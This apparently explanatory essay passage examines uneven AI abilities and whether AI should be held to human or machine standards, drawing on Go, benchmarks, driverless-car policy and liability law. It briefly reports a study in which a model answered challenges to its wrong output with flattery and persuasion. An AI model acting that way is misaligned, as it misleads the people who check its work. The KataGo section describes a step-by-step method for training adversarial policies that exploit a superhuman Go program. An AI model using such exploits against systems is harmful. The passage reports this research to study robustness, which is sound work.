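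The clearest demonstration of jaggedness comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, which ought to protect it against weaknesses, since each version faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. An idealised form of this training provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

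Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses by training a second program to beat KataGo. They call this program an adversary, and its way of playing is an adversarial policy, one found by searching for another player's weaknesses and not by learning to play well in general. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary began with random settings and played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats.
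2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position into that network, but the attack did not use its internal settings.
3. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it never learned to imitate KataGo.
4. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead.

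The first adversary exploited a scoring loophole by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games.

They then repeated the process against the repaired program, and the new adversary found a flaw in KataGo's actual play. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger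 than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move. A search of that size would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and even novices beat it. It was trained only to beat KataGo, so it learned moves that work against a player with KataGo's weakness and fail against anyone else.

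People can copy the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games, played the same way, and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anybody. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The adversary program did much worse against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman.

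The contest was arguably unfair, but that doesn't explain why a person can carry out the attack by hand, or why a beginner can learn to defend against it from a short explanation. No human player has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them for the equivalent of several years of computing, and such a search might reveal a fatal weakness in anyone. Still, a human player would change tactics after losing a few games in the same way.

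### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, it found a variation that won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

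- **Practice positions.** They attacked versions of KataGo from December 2023 and May 2024, which had had more than twice as much practice with cyclic positions.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest adversary.
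- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can connect distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top human players.

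Each defence worked against attacks that the program had already faced. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. It kept its older defences, probably because its training data still included games against all those adversaries. It did worse against new ones. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, is the source of the 27% figure in the table.

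| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
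| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari", trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari", trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exposed a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the atari attack, despite its different name, is still an attack on a ring of stones, as is the one that beat the vision transformer.

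The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The atari attack almost stopped working once KataGo looked further ahead, and the attackers' win rates generally fell well below the original 97%. But attacking still took fairly little computing. The final adversary of the nine rounds used about 26% of the computing used to train the program it beat, and the atari adversary used less than 5%.

The rings in cyclic attacks differ in size and in the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues say that a human finds them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games without learning a general rule about rings. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design caused this failure. The researchers suspect self-play, though they haven't proved it, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions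 that neither side would choose.

Other designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer parts. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than an ordinary network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable. They also think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a more efficient way to generate them.

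### Are general-purpose models becoming more even?

KataGo only plays Go, whereas language models learn from text on almost every subject. Early evidence suggested that their abilities were still uneven. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which management consultants used AI for realistic tasks. According to Gans's summary, AI substantially improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". Much stronger models have replaced the ones available then, so the experiment is weak evidence of where the boundary lies now.

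*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a more recent study from the company Clio AI, found a gap between explaining an idea and using it. It gave 16 models 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company, sets a 48-hour deadline and demands 60 days in which the company may not talk to anyone else. An experienced adviser would suspect that the buyer thinks the company is worth more than the offer. Models tended instead to calculate the value of the company's future cash flow and compare it with the price.

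The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised the real problem in 27.9% of tasks. Models could explain the relevant idea correctly when asked about it directly, so they failed to apply knowledge they had. Answers that missed the real problem still met about half of the less important marking criteria, which suggests they were competent answers to the wrong question. Maloo chose tasks that would mislead a careless reader, so 27.9% is not an estimate of how often models succeed at ordinary office work. Newer models may also score higher.

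The models often failed on different tasks. Of all the tasks that at least one of the top two models passed, both passed only 31.7%. Sending each task to the most suitable of the top eight models would have raised the pass rate to 50.7%, nearly twice that of the best model alone. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone knows in advance which model to use.

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on skills such as judging their own answers, working out what other people believe, and planning. They gave a shorter version of the test to 36 people in three groups: engineers, PhD students and high-school students. For each skill, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which averaged 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 points for the human groups.

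The range shows how much models differ from one another on the same skill, so it doesn't show that a model's abilities are about five times as uneven as a person's. The comparison is also unequal because it sets 18 individual models against the averages of three groups of 12 people, and averaging hides most of the differences between individuals. Measuring unevenness would require comparing the strengths and weaknesses of each model with those of each person.

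Their other results are more useful here because they show that a typical model's abilities were uneven compared with people's. The median model scored 26.9% higher than the best human group on social awareness and 8.7% higher on awareness of its situation. But even the weakest human group beat the median model by 18.1% on judging one's own thinking and by 50.6% on self-awareness. The 50.6% figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers left out two of the four self-awareness tasks, which made no sense for people, and set the human score on a third at 100% after a pilot test.

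Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score and was the only model to score above 50 on every skill, which is a sign of some progress. But as overall scores rose, models tended to get worse at listing which facts they had used to solve a problem and at giving consistent answers to questions about themselves. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

These studies show that stronger models do better on average, and that large gaps remained in the models they tested. They don't settle whether the gaps are closing. To find out, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same wide range of tasks and see whether the weakest skills catch up with the strongest. As Gans's bridge shows, the weak spots could also stop mattering to most users even if the models' skills remain just as uneven.

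### Human experts are specialists too

People's skills are also narrower than they look. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace far more of the pieces than a beginner, but this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were arranged at random. Masters remember real positions well because they recognise groups of pieces from the many games they have seen, not because their memories are unusually good in general. A random board contains few such groups. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups appear by chance.

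The chess master and the trained network are both very good with patterns they have practised, but the skill doesn't extend to cases that lack those patterns. The master's weakness is less dangerous, because nobody needs to remember random chess positions, and the master can still see where every piece is and work out what it can do. The cyclic attack, by contrast, defeated KataGo in legal games of Go, the one task it was built for.

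People also seem better than machines at fixing a weakness once they know about it. A Go player who has heard how the cyclic attack works can watch for rings of any size, whereas KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to new variations.

This difference affects how much we can learn from a test. A school can test a pupil on 20 sums and reasonably assume that she can do similar ones, because children who can do long division can nearly always add. Examiners know from long experience which human skills go together. They have much less experience with machines, and the same assumptions may be wrong for them.

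### What one result says about another

A system can have one skill and lack another, so a mistake in one domain is weak evidence about its ability in a different one. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", for example, has little to do with whether it can summarise a contract or translate a letter, though it would matter to someone who wanted it to check spelling or count characters. A failure is evidence about other tasks to the extent that they depend on the same skill. In Tsiokos's game, a network that misreads the total in slot 1 may set the switch wrongly and get several later predictions wrong as a result, while having no information about slot 2 does no harm.

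The same reasoning applies to success. A model that does well in a law exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but it may still miss the point of a real contract, as many models did in Maloo's tasks.

Success within a single domain can also be misleading. KataGo's superhuman record came from ordinary games, in which opponents hardly ever tried to capture large rings of stones. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness in the years since KataGo's release, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program. Its record was good evidence that it was reliable on average, but almost no evidence of how it would perform in the worst case.

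How much this matters depends on who uses the system and for what. A student who uses KataGo to review her own games will probably never see it lose a ring of stones. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud faces criminals who can try thousands of small variations until one gets through, and will then reuse that one.

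## The case for judging AI against the people it would replace

A bank that knows its fraud detector has weak spots still has to decide whether to use it. Without the detector, clerks would have to check the payments, and clerks miss fraud too. People who defend the human standard think this is the comparison that matters. Their argument has four steps:

1. Somebody has to do the work, and if a machine doesn't, a person will.
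2. People make mistakes, and some of those mistakes do harm.
3. If the machine would do less harm than the person, every month without it costs the difference.
4. Waiting for a perfect machine therefore does more harm than using one that is only better than a person.

Driverless cars are the usual example. A few days before Christmas 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation before crossing. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so some cars stopped and blocked traffic. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, points out that this made the local news although nobody was hurt. The deaths of about 115 Americans on an average day in crashes involving human drivers do not make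 the news. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that this double standard leads to more deaths because it delays the spread of safer cars.

Slotkin's two numbers can't be compared directly, since the 115 deaths come from the whole country's driving and Waymo's fleet is small. A fair comparison needs rates per mile. He also cites Waymo's own per-mile figure, which is 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads.

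Isaac Ben-Israel applies the argument to AI agents in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*. The alternative to an agent is generally a person, who may be tired, distracted or angry, and may hide a mistake or act dishonestly. Ben-Israel still wants to limit what agents can access and have people monitor them who can step in. He objects only to demanding proof that agents will never cause harm, because neither people nor any important technology has met that standard.

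The first step of the argument, that a person would do the work if the AI didn't, isn't always true. If Google didn't put AI Overviews above its search results, no person would write them, and users would read the list of links. In a case like this, the fair comparison is between the overviews and the links.

### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, estimates how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

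Their model estimates road deaths for each year, with and without driverless cars. In simplified form, the number of lives saved in a year is

*D* × *s* × *r*

- *D* is the number of people who would die on the roads that year without driverless cars.
- *s* is the share of all driving that driverless cars do.
- *r* is how much safer they are than human drivers.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With that many deaths, driverless cars that did 10% of the driving and were 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600.

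*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) lists the full model's other inputs, including how much total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether driverless cars lead people to travel more. Users choose values for these inputs, which the model doesn't predict, and see the results.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations. Early launch saved more lives in the short term in most of them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were about the same, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these imagined futures:

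| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the simple formula, if *D* stays at 37,000 and *s* and *r* rise steadily between the dates in the table, early launch saves about 777,000 lives and late launch about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growing traffic, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early launch therefore does better mainly because people start switching to driverless cars sooner, and the 10% advantage at launch contributes very little. RAND also expects the cars to improve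 faster when they drive more.

That last assumption may be wrong. Suppose developers could make cars 90% safer by 2035 through testing alone, and sold none before then. If the cars took 30 years to reach 80% of all driving, the formula gives about 533,000 lives saved, fewer than with early launch. If buyers' trust in the safer cars cut that to ten years, the total would be about 799,000, slightly more than with early launch. Ten years would be extremely quick, because many cars stay on the road for longer than that. But RAND's result covers the 500 combinations that its researchers tried, and it might not hold in a future where delay builds trust without slowing progress.

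Kalra didn't recommend launching driverless cars as soon as they were safer than the average driver. She warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of any outcome, and thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the research.

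### Simple rules and expert judgement

Psychologists compared imperfect methods with human judgement long before driverless cars existed. In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians predict what will happen to their patients better than a simple statistical rule does. Such a rule might predict which patients will return to hospital within a month by adding one point for living alone, two for a hospital stay in the past year and three for a weak heart. Its obvious fault is that it leaves out everything else about the patient.

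Even so, such rules do well. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found that the rule almost always did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of studies on health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

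One likely reason for their success is consistency. The same three facts always produce the same score, whereas a doctor may weigh them differently at the end of a long shift. People also seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it.

These findings support the human standard because they show that a method with obvious faults can still be the best available. A hospital that rejected a rule because it was sometimes wrong would go back to human judgment, which is usually no more accurate.

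The studies are narrower than the argument, however. They compared two ways of drawing a conclusion from a set of facts, and somebody still had to examine the patient and discover the weak heart. Meehl also recognised that a person sometimes knows something the rule leaves out. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Such exceptions have to be rare, because an expert who overruled the formula in half of all cases would lose most of its benefit.

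### Driving rules in Britain and Germany

Governments have begun to write the human standard into law. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle drives itself safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", which leaves open what is acceptable. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims:

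- Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".
- Roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

Driverless cars could crash less often per mile than careful drivers and still increase the total number of crashes. If they had half as many crashes per mile, but cheap rides tripled the amount of driving, total crashes would rise by half.

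The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. Parliament has to approve the final version, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expects that version to reach Parliament in 2027.

The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had earlier put forward three possible safety standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

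The Department for Transport chose the careful and competent driver as its standard over the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that careful and competent driving is also the legal benchmark for people. Some of those consulted thought this too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. It also expected a higher standard to delay cars that might save lives, which is the same reasoning as RAND's. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the choice, though techUK is a trade association whose members want to sell the technology.

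The draft lists ten principles, most of which describe good driving, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It sets no target such as "50% fewer collisions", because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to provide the data. The Department for Transport reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is weaker for machines than for people, because a vehicle with uneven skills could drive perfectly in the test and still fail in a situation that any learner could handle. As a partial safeguard, the law also requires the government to report every year on how the vehicles perform in use.

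Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel led by a former constitutional judge, drew up 20 rules. The second allows automated driving to be licensed only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the panel called a "positive balance of risks". Under the third, risks that technology can't remove are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road if the balance is positive. Under the sixth, introducing them may be ethically required if they can prevent harm. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted a plan to put the panel's results into practice.

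The ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, which seems to conflict with a balance of risks. If a machine kills 90 people where human drivers would have killed 100, it might spare 40 of those 100 and kill 30 others who would have lived. The two rules are compatible because they apply at different times. The ninth applies when a car is about to crash and its steering could determine who is hit. The balance of risks applies when an official licenses the car. At that point nobody knows who the victims would be, and a positive balance can lower the risk for everyone.

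A fall in total deaths doesn't always make everyone safer. Suppose driverless cars cut deaths among people in cars from 100 a year to 40, but raised deaths among cyclists from 20 to 30. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 70, but cyclists would be in more danger for the benefit of people in cars. Under the sixth principle in the British draft, which addresses this problem, developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

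### Which human?

"Better than a human" can mean very different things, even for one task. Imagine that careful drivers do 90% of all driving and have one injury crash per million miles. Drunk or distracted drivers do the other 10% and have 11 crashes per million miles. The average is then two. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one, and its effect depends on whom it replaces:

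| Drivers who switch to the machine | Their crashes per million miles before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 1.5 | −25% |
| Only drunk or distracted drivers | 11 | 1.5 | −86% |
| Only careful drivers | 1 | 1.5 | +50% |

The British standard would keep this car off the road, even though crashes would fall by a quarter if everyone used it. A standard based on the average driver would allow it, but careful drivers who switched would be worse off. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly objects that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide differences in experience, impairment and driving conditions. The British draft partly addresses this by asking developers to use data from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

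The argument from the human alternative depends on the harm that would happen without the machine. This suggests comparing the machine with whoever would actually do the work, in the conditions in which they would do it. On this view, "careful and competent" is partly a different kind of standard, because it describes how people ought to drive, and many people don't drive that way.

An expert is the right comparison if an expert would otherwise do the job. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for automated lane-keeping whose standard is a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. Very few of the people such a system would replace drive that well. In medicine, a patient who can readily see a specialist has reason to ask whether an AI is as good as the specialist. A less accurate system might still help a patient who would otherwise go six months without a diagnosis while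 waiting for an appointment.

At four in the morning, an AI may read scans better than the tired doctor on duty but worse than the same doctor after a night's sleep. If the hospital can't change its rota, the tired doctor is the real alternative to the AI. If it can, comparing the AI only with a tired doctor makes the AI look more useful than it is.

The most demanding comparison for an AI is with a person who uses the same AI. Suppose a doctor working alone misses ten tumours in every 100, the AI alone misses six, and the two together miss four. The AI beats the doctor, but a hospital that replaced the doctor with the AI would miss 50% more tumours than one that used both. Using both costs more than using the AI alone, and it isn't always more accurate, because people can come to accept a machine's mistakes. Still, a hospital that has bought the AI could use it with or without the doctor,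 so it should compare the two options.

The human alternative also changes over time. The driver a machine would replace in 2035 may have a car that brakes automatically in an emergency and therefore crash less often than a driver did in 2016. RAND's model allows for this by letting ordinary cars become safer. A company that keeps comparing its system with old crash statistics will make the system look better than it is.

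### Fewer errors, more harm

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than the person it would replace can still do more damage. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an AI pay its bills. A clerk makes four mistakes in every 100 payments and the AI makes two. The clerk's mistakes are mostly small slips, such as paying a bill twice, and cost an average of £100 to put right. The AI sometimes accepts a forged invoice that would have made the clerk suspicious, so its mistakes cost an average of £300. For every 100 payments, the AI's mistakes therefore cost £600 and the clerk's cost £400.

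| | Mistakes per 100 payments | Average cost of a mistake | Expected cost per 100 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 4 | £100 | £400 |
| AI | 2 | £300 | £600 |

The AI errs half as often, but each of its errors costs three times as much, so the expected harm rises by half.

Defenders of the human standard can accept this example and still hold their view. They would reply that the company should compare total harm, which is lower for the clerk. The AI would do less harm than the clerk only if its average mistake cost less than £200. The same reasoning can favour a machine that makes more mistakes. An AI that made six mistakes per 100 payments, at £50 each, would cost £300 and do less harm than the clerk. RAND's model already takes this approach by counting deaths rather than driving errors, as does the German rule, which requires a reduction in harm.

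This is a good reply, but it makes the human standard harder to apply, because counting mistakes is fairly easy and estimating harm requires knowing how bad the worst ones will be. Suppose the AI's usual mistakes cost only £100 each, so that their total cost is half the clerk's, but once in 100,000 payments it sends £1 million to a criminal. That rare failure adds £1,000 to the expected cost of every 100 payments and brings the total to £1,200, three times the clerk's. A company that tried the AI on 1,000 payments would have a 99% chance of missing this failure.

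## The case for judging AI as a machine

The company that is thinking of letting an AI pay its bills already uses an accounting program to add up invoices and a database to store suppliers' addresses. Nobody rechecks the sums or phones suppliers to confirm the addresses. If either program were wrong in two cases out of 100, the company would ask for its money back, even though its clerk is wrong in four.

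Supporters of the machine standard expect AI to be as reliable as other machines. Per Axbom (2025), a designer and writer on digital ethics, finds it "bizarre" to excuse AI's mistakes by saying that people make them too. "I use a calculator when I want the right answer, ALL THE TIME," he writes. He also argues that AI doesn't make mistakes at all, because it only follows its human-made programming. But a hallucination is still what Turing called an error of conclusion, and knowing that the machine worked as designed doesn't help a person who relied on the answer.

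Owners of ordinary machines treat their faults as defects. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. Customers demanded replacements anyway, and Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Intel had sold the chip to divide correctly, so the fact that people make far more mistakes at long division did not excuse the error.

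### The cost of checking

A tool saves much less time if its user has to check everything it produces. Imagine an analyst who needs 60 minutes to write a short report, or 20 minutes to check one that an AI has written. If the AI's report is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own. If *e* is the share of the AI's reports that are wrong, each report takes her an average of

20 + 60*e* minutes

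At an error rate of 10%, that comes to 26 minutes. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.1%, saves her only about six minutes more. If she could stop checking, she would save the other 20. Most of the remaining benefit therefore comes when the tool is reliable enough to use without checking.

When she can stop checking the reports depends on how long an undetected mistake takes to fix. If it takes ten hours, skipping the check saves time on average once fewer than about 4% of the reports are wrong. If it takes 1,000 hours, the error rate has to be below about one in 3,000. These figures assume that she catches every mistake when she checks, which is optimistic, because people tend to check less carefully once they are used to a machine.

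Checking some work takes as long as doing it. The obvious way to check a long column of figures by hand is to add it up again, so a calculator that needed checking every time would be worthless.

Chatbots can also make checking harder by defending their answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they challenged answers they believed were wrong, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

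### Amodei's comparison with people

In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defended comparing AI with people. He said that it depends on how one measures hallucination, but he suspected that models hallucinate less than people do, though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he cited tests in which Claude models answered factual questions more accurately than human participants. According to Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans*, he also pointed out that people err in many professions, including politics and the media.

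The quiz results are weak evidence, because they came from Anthropic's internal tests and because people at work can usually look facts up. For many questions, the alternative to a chatbot is a reference book or a database, so the comparison with machines still applies.

Amodei was also answering a different question from Axbom's. According to Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, his larger point was that hallucinations would not prevent Anthropic from building AI with human-level intelligence. Turing would have agreed that mistakes don't rule out intelligence. But a customer can accept that a system is intelligent and still find it too unreliable to buy.

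A better objection to the calculator comparison is that developers never meant to build a calculator. A contributor to *Studies of human error rate*, a discussion on LessWrong, complains that people spent decades getting software to behave less like a database and are now surprised that it doesn't behave like one. A program that can discuss a novel or guess what a badly worded email means has to go beyond stored facts, and it will sometimes get things wrong. This explains the mistakes, but it isn't a reason to use such a program for work that a database does better.

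Comparing AI with people can also mislead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI versus the clumsy human mind*, argues that humans and silicon machines are "importantly different". An employer who hears that a new clerk makes few mistakes can guess what those mistakes will look like. The employer can infer less from the same error rate in a machine if, as Amodei says, its mistakes are more surprising.

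### Careless people and defective products

Courts have long judged people and products by different tests. When a person causes an injury, the usual test is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a plumber repairs a pipe as carefully as a competent plumber would and it bursts anyway, he was not negligent, and the householder can't win damages from him on that ground.

Product liability does not depend on how careful the manufacturer was. If a factory inspects its kettles as thoroughly as it can, but one in a million leaves with a loose wire and electrocutes someone, the manufacturer still has to pay because the kettle was defective. Lawyers call this strict liability, or liability without fault.

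The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake was decided by the test used for people. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, as a page linked from the reply explained, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and it refused Moffatt a refund.

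Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won C$650.88 in damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), adjudicator Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

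The tribunal applied a negligence test, but part of its reasoning is close to Axbom's. Rivers compared the chatbot with an ordinary web page, not with a call-centre employee, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. But the case doesn't settle whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would be liable, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Steve Hedley (2024) also cautioned, in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

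### The new European rules

European law will soon apply the test for products to AI more clearly. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and its preamble names AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers.

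A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Several details of the directive and its preamble matter for AI:

- A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not by itself protect a developer.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
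- The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume what is missing once the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.
- A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

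The last of these would be hard to use as a defence for hallucinations, since researchers have published proofs about why they occur. Whether it would cover a flaw like KataGo's is less clear, because nobody noticed the flaw for years, but the researchers who went looking found it with existing methods.

The directive requires a product to be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, not perfectly safe. A court could decide that people are entitled to expect a driverless car to be as safe as a careful driver. That would bring back the human standard as a way of deciding whether a product is defective.

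The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. The directive doesn't treat information as a product either. If a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose, one side could argue that the software is defective, and the other that it only supplied false information, like a book with a misprint. It isn't yet clear which argument would win.

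A second European law, the AI Act, sets requirements that apply before anyone is hurt. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, keep it consistent throughout the system's life, and state the level in the instructions for use. The article does not set a minimum accuracy. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

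The two laws could reinforce each other. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer whose system is less accurate than declared under Article 15 might therefore find it harder to defend an injury claim.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott argues that judging machines as products can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppliers of machines are likely to face strict liability, whereas people pay only if they were careless. A machine can therefore be safer than a person and still cost its supplier more in compensation.

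Suppose a taxi firm's human drivers have 100 crashes a year, half of them due to carelessness, and each crash does £100,000 of damage. If the firm built its own driverless cars, they would have 60 crashes a year, 20 of which a careful driver would have avoided.

| | Crashes | Crashes the firm pays for | Cost to the firm | Crashes without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, negligence | 100 | 50 | £5 million | 50 |
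| Driverless cars, strict liability | 60 | 60 | £6 million | 0 |
| Driverless cars, negligence | 60 | 20 | £2 million | 40 |

Under strict liability, the firm would save £1 million in compensation by keeping the more dangerous drivers. Abbott proposes that suppliers should be liable only for negligence if they can show that their machine is safer than a reasonable person. A court would examine what the machine did, without having to find a fault in its design, and the supplier would pay if a reasonable person would have done better. Abbott restates the proposal in *Reasonable Robots* (2020).

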